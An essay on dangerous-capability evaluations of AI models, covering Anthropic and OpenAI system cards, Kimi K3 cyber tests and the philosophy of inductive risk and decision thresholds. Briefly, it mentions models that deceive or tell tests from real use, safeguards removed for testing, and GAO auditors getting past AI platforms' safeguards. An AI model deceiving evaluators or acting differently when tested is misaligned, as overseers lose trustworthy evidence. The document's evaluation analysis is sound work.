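# Can parties with opposed aims rely on the same dangerous-capability evaluation?

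## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and who relies on it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. These evaluations mostly cover large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and harms from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside their operators' control. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and under what restrictions.

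The people who read these results often have opposed aims. They include a company that wants to sell the model and a campaigner who wants the company to stop building models like it, as well as someone defending a computer network and someone planning to break into it.

Dangerous-capability evaluation took its present shape in 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers separately assess a new model's capability to cause extreme harm and its propensity to do so. Examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, and the ability to tell a test from real use. As a rule of thumb, it suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause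 extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions. People who disagree about how likely misuse is can therefore still ask the same question about ability, though this leaves open whether "dangerous" is a neutral word for the answer.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to guide decisions about training, deployment and security, and to keep policymakers and other outsiders informed. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly.

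### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. One trial in this card, on virology, included every step of a typical evaluation.

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat model, a stated account of who would use the model to cause which harm, and by what steps. In Anthropic's CB-1 threat model, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it, with significant help from the model. A threat model has to specify the actor because the same help is more useful to some people than to others. Advice on an experiment, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot get the materials. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026),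 from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as arriving with part of a ladder already built from money, skill, materials and access, to which the model adds some of the missing rungs.

Evaluators cannot let people build a weapon, so they test a proxy task instead. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. These participants had more training than the people in the threat model, and they did no laboratory work. Anthropic stressed that a large gap remains between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

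The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. A model that refuses to help gets the same score as one that can't. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests removed, and gave it search and research tools. Participants had 16 hours of working time over three days. Anthropic also ran the model five more times on its own, with a wider set of tools, to check whether the participants had left some of its ability unused.

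Anthropic used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each marking an error that would be enough to make the whole procedure fail. The 12 participants who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten who worked with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and the model on its own averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic reported a significant improvement over a control group of six who had only the internet. It claimed only a better average for the difference between the two models, and groups this small can support little more than that.

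The next step is to compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. This takes judgment. In the trial, Anthropic's mark for a notable result was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, far below the 4.3 recorded. But that mark applied only to the trial. The threshold itself is the CB-1 description, which contains no number, and Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes it. In a separate exercise, experts rated the model's help, and the result reached the level that Anthropic treats as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, so the company had to weigh this against the trial result.

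In the last step, Anthropic responded by applying the protections that go with CB-1, which are classifiers that screen for dangerous content in real time and controls on who may have an exemption. It has since applied the same caution to other models without a firm verdict. In the Anthropic Transparency Hub, a public summary of its tests, the company describes releasing Claude Sonnet 5.5 while "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, a higher threshold that concerns novel weapons. By June 2026, it was calling the same conclusion much less clear for the stronger Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

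*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same routine and sets out what must be true for a negative result to be reassuring. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats. The proxy task must be one that a model has to be able to do before it can do the dangerous task. The elicitation must have brought out what the model can do. If any of these conditions fails, a dangerous model can pass, which is the main weakness of negative results.

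### Four forms of test

The cheapest form of evaluation is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1, against an expert average of 0.221. Small differences in these scores are a poor basis for ranking models. According to the same card, Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's old version of the test, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated version. Anthropic does not regard differences of that size as meaningful. Question sets also lose value once models have seen them in training. For that reason, Scale AI has kept private the data for DualChem, a 600-question chemistry set it built with the US government's testing institute,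 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

In agent tasks, the model works through a long job by itself, using tools. The British and American institutes gave such tasks to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026 and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, starts from a software vulnerability and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3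 also completed an attack on a simulated network. That network was undefended, the testers had planted a route through it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against a real company.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an adversary would and then rate what they got. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 4, on which 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means insight that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two of the chemists put the model level with a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it 0. With a panel that small, the choice of experts can affect the ratings as much as the model's ability does.

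An uplift trial, such as the virology trial above, measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. It comes closest to what a threat model describes, but the result depends heavily on which task the participants do. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which access to AI had no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

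Trials with people are slow and expensive, and developers do not run them for every model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 for chemical and biological risk in July 2026, it ran only automated tests, reasoning that the model could do no more than Mythos 5 already could.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran the majority of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some. OpenAI worked with the security firm Irregular to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, in its most striking comparison, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

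The United Kingdom has the best-established government tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which started in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems after about two years. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was recently renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has a budget of $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), in November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

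Much of this testing depends on the developers' consent. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, but AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra three days later.

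### Who reads the results, and what they want

A developer wants a result that lets it release the model. A low score makes release easier, but a high score doesn't necessarily prevent it. OpenAI stated in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. It said that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and launched the model.

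A campaigner who wants a pause would treat the same finding as a reason to stop development. Barnett and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that regulation halt development when evaluations show unacceptable danger or when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. A low score alone would therefore not be enough for the developer to continue.

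Regulators and legislators need findings they can act on and defend in public. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented AISI's work as a way to gain AI's benefits for growth and public services while keeping safety in view. In an American case from November 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, used it to call for legislation. The auditors meanwhile agreed with Anthropic that they had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare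 the platforms.

A rival developer reads an evaluation to see where it stands in the field. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its strongest models closed. Clark (2026) reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that AISI had found a shrinking gap in cyber ability between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The finding was about other companies' products, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret it.

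Rival states also use evaluation results to judge the gap between their models. London and Washington use the Kimi K3 figures to judge the threat from a Chinese model and how far American models are still ahead. Officials in Beijing can use the same figures to judge how much work remains.

An attacker wants a capable tool that does not refuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work and that the model helped without objection. A security team can use the same finding to decide which systems to patch first. The attacker and the security team have opposed aims, but both do better with an accurate finding than with a wrong one.

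### Shared reliance

Shared reliance means that two or more parties use the same evaluation result as a premise in their own decisions, regardless of their aims. A party relies on a result if a different result would have given it reason to decide differently.

Parties can rely on the same evaluation without agreeing about policy. OpenAI took Astra's Critical rating as a reason for stricter protections, and a campaigner can take it as a reason for not letting anyone release such a model. Both base their arguments on the claim that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws.

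It also doesn't require one party to trust the other. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), written by outside reviewers, uses results that Anthropic published but urges the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

Two parties can, however, cite the same number without relying on the evaluation. Suppose two politicians quote Kimi K3's 32%, one to show that Chinese models are dangerous and the other to show that China is behind. If each would have given the same speech had the figure been 10% or 60%, neither relied on the evaluation, because the number didn't affect what either of them decided.

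For any evaluation that opposed parties might share, we can ask whether they can judge the result by common epistemic standards and whether they will accept it. Epistemic standards, such as validity, replication and error rates, are standards for whether a claim is true or well supported. The two answers can differ, because a party may reject a sound test whose result harms its interests, and all the parties may accept a poor test because it suits them for the moment.

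## Where values enter between a result and a decision

If a developer and a campaigner are to judge an evaluation by the same epistemic standards, neither one's goals can decide whether the result is well supported. Philosophers of science call this demand the value-free ideal. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) states it as a rule that the justification of scientific findings should not rest on non-epistemic values, such as moral or political ones. Arguments about the ideal go back at least to the German sociologist Max Weber in the early twentieth century. Betz gives two reasons for it. The first, for which he cites Weber, is that people who rely on science in their private lives lose some of their autonomy if the findings depend on someone else's moral assumptions. The second is that experts who build their politics into their findings take the choice of collective goals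 away from democratically elected institutions.

Morally neutral science would be useful to parties with opposed aims. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, describes the common belief that science is a "court of appeal" for people with opposing moral views. For example, two theories of social justice may depend on conflicting claims about what happens when a society distributes benefits in a certain way. Researchers can test those claims without favouring either theory.

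The ideal allows values at the edges of research. Douglas (2000) points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that almost everyone accepts that values help decide which problems scientists study, which methods are too unethical to use, and what society does with the results. Anthropic made such choices when it decided to test for biological weapons, and when it asked people to write a protocol without letting them make a virus. The dispute is about the work in between, when researchers set up the test, record the data and interpret them. According to Sikorski, one of the ideal's more recent defenders, philosophers generally regarded it as obsolete for about thirty years.

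### The argument from inductive risk

The main argument against the ideal starts from inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave it its classic form. He thought the usual arguments too weak. Choosing to study one problem rather than another involves values, but a defender can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Scientists have biases, but a defender can call those a fault to correct. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement in the method itself. Applied to dangerous-capability evaluation, his argument runs as follows:

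1. Evaluators accept or reject hypotheses, such as "this model cannot help a novice to make a known biological weapon".
2. Evidence never makes such a hypothesis certain.
3. An evaluator who accepts it has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So evaluators make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We would want to be very sure that the drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison, but we would accept much less certainty that the buckles had no defects. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before their first atomic explosion, and why they had thought that probability was high enough.

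In statistics, researchers make this decision when they choose a significance level. Those who choose 5% accept that they will report an effect in about one in twenty experiments where there is none. A stricter level gives fewer of these false positives but more false negatives, where researchers miss a real effect. Douglas stresses that with any given experiment they can only trade one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, they need a better experiment, for example one with more subjects.

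Few people dispute that evidence falls short of certainty. Douglas (2009) notes in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* that a gap always remains between evidence and theory, even in sciences that predict very well. The gap is much wider in a virology trial with 12 participants.

Rudner wrote about the point at which a scientist accepts a hypothesis. In her 2000 paper, Douglas argued that the same problem arises earlier, while researchers are still producing the data. Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on this study. Pathologists evaluated the same slides three times and got different tumour counts each time: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. The seven pathologists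 on the 1990 panel could not agree even with a new classification system that was meant to be clearer, so they voted. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, at some risk to public health, while calling them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would help if the borderline slides were spread evenly across the dose groups. In this study most of them came from the higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise high-dose slides from other damage to the liver.

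Graders of dangerous-capability evaluations are likely to face the same difficulty. In Anthropic's virology trial, for example, graders may have had to decide whether a doubtful step in a written protocol was bad enough to count as a critical failure. A grader who counts every doubtful step as a critical failure makes the model look less capable. The average number of critical failures can therefore already reflect judgements about which grading mistakes to avoid.

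*The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) explains that Douglas, in her later work, does not allow values to count as evidence. Under this limit, an evaluator can consider the consequences of wrongly believing that a model is harmless, but can't believe it is harmless because that would be good news. This rules out wishful thinking, but it doesn't bring opposed parties into agreement, because the same mistake can harm one far more than the other.

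### Does science have its own standard of enough?

The philosopher Isaac Levi answered Rudner in 1960. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that the moral consequences of error have to set the standard for acceptance. As Audi recounts, Levi mainly argued that someone can accept a hypothesis without choosing to act on it for any particular purpose. Audi applies this to Rudner's drug, which a scientist may accept as non-toxic, plan to test further, and still refuse to support for general use. For Levi, the standard can come from science's own rules of inference, and a scientist committed to those rules needs no further value judgement in each case. He left open whether the rules would set the same minimum probability for every investigator.

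This is a good reply in a field with settled rules, but dangerous-capability evaluation has few of them. Anthropic, for example, set its own threshold for a notable result in its virology trial. Even settled rules reflect someone's values. Magnus gives the example of a student who applies the 5% significance level without understanding the trade-off behind it. The student's own values don't affect the result, but the convention still reflects how earlier scientists weighed the two kinds of error. Opposed parties may still prefer a convention that neither of them chose with the present case in mind.

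Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) take the defence further in a recent draft, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* The two philosophers deny that science's internal standards leave the threshold of evidence arbitrary. Everyone grants that scientific knowledge is fallible, they argue, but it doesn't follow that moral values must settle how much evidence is enough. On their account, a significance test helps researchers decide whether an effect in the data is real, but accepting a theory takes much more, including evidence from other methods that eliminates rival explanations. They also think that if the threshold depended on social values, scientists might close some debates too early and would find consensus harder to reach, because people have no agreed way to settle disputes about those values.

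Their distinction between an effect and a theory fits the virology trial well. The significant improvement that Anthropic reported is an effect on a written task, and it falls well short of showing that a novice could make a weapon. But a developer with a finished model can't leave the question open for decades, as scientists can with a theory. It has to release the model or hold it back, and waiting for more evidence means holding it back. Uygun Tunç and Tunç separate such practical decisions from scientific acceptance. If they are right, values need not affect what counts as evidence, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough to restrict a model.

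### Reporting a probability

Evaluators could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this for scientists in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, leaving decisions to the people who use the results. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. In that case, a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for both will fail one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide by their own standard.

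The users then need a rule for turning a probability into a decision. Jeffrey uses the standard one, which is to choose the act with the greater expected value. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let C1 be the cost of a needless restriction, meaning how much worse off a party is if it restricts a harmless model than if it releases it. Let C2 be the cost of a missed danger, meaning how much worse off the party is if it releases a dangerous model than if it restricts it. A party that restricts has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it loses C1 only if the model is harmless. A party that releases has an expected cost of p × C2. Restriction is therefore the better choice when

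p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The probability above which a party should restrict depends only on the ratio of C1 to C2. A party that considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a needless restriction should restrict at any probability above 10%, whether it counts in money or in lives. The party estimates p from evidence and sets C1 and C2 according to its values. MacGillivray (2019) argues for a separation of this kind, with value judgements made in a structured analysis of the decision rather than mixed informally into the assessment of risk.

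Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and that 10% of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, which is 47%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 8 here, because a flag is 8 times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. The odds of danger were 1 to 9 before the test, so after a flag they are 8 to 9, or 47%.

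The figure is only 47%, even with a test this good, because danger was uncommon to begin with. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* has a medical example with a likelihood ratio of 95 to 2. If one person in a thousand has the disease, the probability of infection after a positive result is only about 5%.

Suppose a developer and a health ministry both learn that the test has flagged a model, and both accept that the probability of danger is 47%. The developer would lose many sales through a needless restriction and bear little of the harm from a missed danger, so it weights these errors 3 and 1. Its threshold for restricting the model is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so it releases the model. The ministry weights the same errors 1 and 9, which gives a threshold of 10%, so it restricts the model. They reach opposite decisions, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

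Only the ministry relies on the test. Before the test, the probability of danger was exactly at the ministry's threshold. If the test had not flagged the model, that probability would have fallen to 2.4% and the ministry would have released it. The developer agrees with the result but does not rely on it for now, because it releases the model either way. It would need a flag with a likelihood ratio above 27 before it restricted anything.

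The two might still agree on a less restrictive measure. Jeffrey observes that someone testing the ice on a lake cannot arrange to fall only partway in, but a developer can partly restrict a model. Suppose that monitoring users would mean a loss of only 0.1 for the developer if the model were harmless, and would prevent half of the harm if it were dangerous. The developer should then monitor users if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. At 47%, it should monitor them even though it won't withhold the model.

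Some parties will refuse to put any number on how common dangerous models are. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the policy whose worst expected cost is smallest. Under this rule, the developer in this example would follow the test, which has an expected cost of 0.2 if the model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is harmless. Always releasing would cost it 1 if the model were dangerous. The ministry would always restrict, because its worst expected cost would then be 1, compared with 1.8 if it followed the test. Their different costs still lead them to different policies, but now the ministry has no use for the result. Jeffrey considered the rule too pessimistic for general use, though he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes right.

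### The probability is itself a claim

Rudner had foreseen the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so must decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

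Douglas sides with Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that estimating uncertainty only pushes the value judgement back one level, where other people are less likely to notice it. She also points out that researchers who study causes of death often use death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how unreliable they are, so the researchers can't give a precise error for their results. Scientists can't just give policymakers the raw data either, because few policymakers could interpret temperature records, for example, without a climatologist.

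Rudner and Douglas are right that an evaluator has to stop checking somewhere. But a mistake in the probability affects a decision only if it moves someone across a threshold. With the 10% prior, the developer would still release and the ministry would still restrict at any likelihood ratio for a flag between 1 and 27, so an evaluator who reported 8 when the truth was 5 would have harmed neither of them. A third party with a threshold of 45% would have grounds for complaint, because the reported ratio implies a probability of 47% and the correct one implies 36%. The value judgement in the estimate is therefore largest when some user's threshold is close to the reported figure, and an evaluator who doesn't know the users' thresholds can't tell when that is.

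Betz responds that advisers can hedge. He accepts that anyone who gives a plain answer under uncertainty has to choose which error rates to tolerate, and that logic and data don't determine that choice. But he denies that advisers have to give plain answers. They can report a range, use several models, or show how the result changes with the significance level. They can also make the finding conditional, so that it holds only for readers who accept certain error rates. Jeffrey wanted a probability, but Betz thinks weaker statements are enough, such as that something is possible. An adviser who hedges enough can make a claim that is beyond reasonable doubt, so the choice of error rate no longer matters. Betz's example to follow is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on climate science.

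Hedging can make a result too vague to act on. In the same example, an evaluator could report that the probability of danger is between 5% and 90%. That range is very unlikely to be wrong, but it includes both the developer's and the ministry's thresholds, so neither would know what to do. A range of 30% to 60% would settle the matter for both, but it is more likely to be wrong. To choose between the two ranges, the evaluator has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the harm of a useless report.

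Critics of Betz make related points. Douglas, in a passage he quotes, holds that dismissing some uncertainty as unimportant always involves a moral judgement. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* contends that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but concludes that science advisers still have to make value judgements, for practical reasons that include the form in which they must communicate their results.

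I find Betz persuasive about what evaluators should aim for, and his critics persuasive about how close they can get.

 

### One error curve, many cut-offs

So far the test has given only a flag or no flag, but most evaluations produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a model is flagged. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well the scores separate dangerous models from harmless ones and where the user sets the cut-off.

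As the cut-off is lowered from the highest score to the lowest, the test goes from flagging nothing to flagging everything, catching more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. Plotting the share of dangerous models flagged against the share of harmless models flagged gives the test's error curve, also known as the receiver operating characteristic. A better test has a curve that comes closer to the point where every dangerous model is flagged and no harmless one is. The curve doesn't depend on what anyone wants or on how common dangerous models are.

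The best point on the curve depends on the prior and on how harmful each kind of error is. A user should flag a model when its score is more than a certain number of times as probable for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. That number is the odds that a model is harmless, multiplied by C1/C2, where C1 is the harm from flagging a harmless model and C2 is the harm from missing a dangerous one. With a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous, the number is 27 for the developer and 1 for the ministry.

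Suppose that the scores of dangerous and harmless models follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one cut-off gives the 80% and 10% in the original example. The table shows the results at that cut-off and at the cut-off that suits each party best. The costs are totals for 1,000 models, assuming the party restricts every flagged model.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Probability of danger if flagged | Cost to developer | Cost to ministry |
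|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's best | 31% | 0.4% | 89% | 81 | 623 |
| Original | 80% | 10% | 47% | 290 | 270 |
| Ministry's best | 86% | 14% | 40% | 404 | 260 |

Without a test, the developer would release everything, at a loss of 100. The strict cut-off reduces its loss to 81, so it now has a reason to rely on the test it ignored before. With the ministry's cut-off its loss would be 404, so it would do better with no test. The ministry's loss without a test would be 900, and the test reduces it at all three cut-offs. The two parties can share the whole error curve and pay for it together, but no single cut-off is best for both.

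Other institutions also differ in which errors they tolerate. Douglas compares emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. A hospital could adopt the courts' standard without learning anything new about heart attacks, because the standard depends on which errors the hospital considers worse.

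Nobody has yet measured such a curve for AI models the way doctors can for a medical test. To find figures like the 80% and 10%, evaluators would first have to agree on what "dangerous" means, and then they would need a large set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

### Verdicts in system cards

Under Jeffrey's proposal, developers would publish the probability that a model is dangerous, and readers would apply their own thresholds. The 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI include many numbers, such as scores, ratings and counts of critical failures, but they state their main conclusions as verdicts. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is what Betz calls a plain hypothesis.

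Anthropic's wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", is more careful. It describes a choice to act as the company would if the model had those capabilities, without committing Anthropic to the claim that it does. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti making the same distinction, that what people call accepting a hypothesis is really choosing an action, which may be the one we would choose if we knew the hypothesis to be true.

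Such wording acknowledges uncertainty, but it gives little help to a reader with different stakes. If the ministry in the example announced only that it was treating a model as dangerous, the developer could infer that the ministry put the probability above 10%. But the developer's decision depends on whether that probability is 11% or 95%, which the announcement leaves out. Verbal hedges are also imprecise. When Anthropic calls its CB-2 conclusion for Mythos 5 much less clear than before, one reader may take that to mean a 10% chance of being wrong and another a 40% chance.

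Verdicts are also hard to combine. Audi describes a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. Someone who accepts every hypothesis that is at least 99.9% probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. A regulator who collected verdicts of "not dangerous" on twenty models would have a milder form of this problem. If each verdict had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one model was dangerous would be 64%. The regulator could calculate this from the twenty probabilities, but not from the verdicts alone.

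Developers do have a reason to avoid a single figure, since without a set of known dangerous models to check it against, a reported 47% could suggest more precision than anyone has. They could more easily follow Betz's advice to vary the error rates and show what changes. In the virology trial, a developer could publish how many participants had fewer than one critical failure, fewer than two, and so on, along with how often independent graders disagreed about a failure. A campaigner and a sales director could then each find the result for the threshold that matters to them.

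## Whether the choice of what to measure is neutral

Two parties can share an error curve only if they agree on which models count as dangerous. Before testing a model, someone has to decide which harms to look for, whose losses count, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and what to score as success. Parties with opposed aims have reasons to make these decisions differently.

Shevlane and colleagues' examples of extreme harm ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. A fraud that took $1,000 from each of a million poor households would ruin many of them but total only $1 billion. Evaluators who look for harm on the larger scale will test for pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, but not for this kind of fraud. A government may also test for things that another government doesn't regard as harms, such as political content.

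People can also disagree about how much elicitation is fair. A developer might say the model should be tested with the tools ordinary customers get. A campaigner might answer that a determined attacker will do more, such as retraining an open-weight model until it stops refusing. Each may be right about the users they have in mind.

The scoring rule can change a result even when everything else stays the same. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench came entirely from partial progress toward a working attack. If the testers had counted only the tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target, it would have scored zero. Someone tracking how fast Chinese models improve would want the first figure, while a network administrator deciding what to patch this week might prefer the second.

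### A word that describes and condemns

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something, as "cruel" and "brave" do. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, treat intelligence as a thick concept, along with health and well-being. They argue that anyone who defines or measures such a concept relies on ethical values to decide where its boundaries lie. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, but "dangerous" is also a thick concept. Someone who calls an ability dangerous claims that it could lead to certain events and that those events would be bad.

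The value judgment in the word "dangerous" causes little disagreement about biological weapons, because the developer and the campaigner both think a pandemic would be terrible. It causes more disagreement about cyberattacks, because a security team wants a tool that can find unknown software flaws, while "dangerous" describes that tool by what an attacker would do with it.

An evaluator could drop the word "dangerous" and instead report that "under threat model T, the model completes step S at rate R". For Kimi K3, T would be an attacker who starts from a known type of software flaw, S would be running code on the target, and R would be 0 out of 41. People who disagree about whether the model is dangerous can all accept that statement.

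The philosopher John McDowell doubted that we can always separate the two parts of a thick concept. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he suggested that someone who didn't understand the evaluative outlook behind a word might not be able to tell which new cases it covers. Evaluators can avoid this problem when they can spell out S in full, since anyone with the right training can check whether code ran on a machine, whatever they think of hacking. The problem is harder to avoid when S is "gives a weapons expert meaningful help", because the raters have to use their own sense of what is meaningful.

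The conditional also leaves open who chooses T, S and R. A developer could publish a hundred true conditionals about steps that its model fails and leave out the few steps it completes. A legislator can't vote on a hundred conditionals, so someone has to judge which of them together amount to a danger. Values still affect which conditionals are selected and how they are summarized, but both sides can check each one.

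### What it means for a model to have a capability

"Capability" also needs a definition, though it sounds more neutral than "dangerous". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that a model is an agent. The definition fits the practice of testing models without their safeguards, since a model that refuses a task might still succeed if it tried.

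An evaluator testing for a capability has to choose a set of problems and a rule for what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin give the example of testing whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The obvious test is to show him some vases and compare his answers with the truth. If all the vases were from the Yuan dynasty, his success would be evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough.

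The question about the vases is one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Harding and Sharadin list several signs of it: the test looks like a good match for the ability, agrees with other tests of the same ability, and differs enough from tests of other abilities. Another sign is ecological validity, meaning the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A company that wants to automate its programming and a campaigner who fears a rogue AI can apply the same standard to the same test and reach different verdicts because they have different conditions in mind.

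Harding and Sharadin also have to decide what counts as the model. They include only the trained mathematical function, and treat filters, hidden instructions and tools as background conditions. On this view, a chatbot doesn't lose a capability when its maker adds a filter that blocks the answer. Refusals that come from training are different, because removing them changes the function. The "helpful-only" version that Anthropic tested may therefore strictly be a different model from the one on sale, and an evaluator needs some reason to think the result applies to both.

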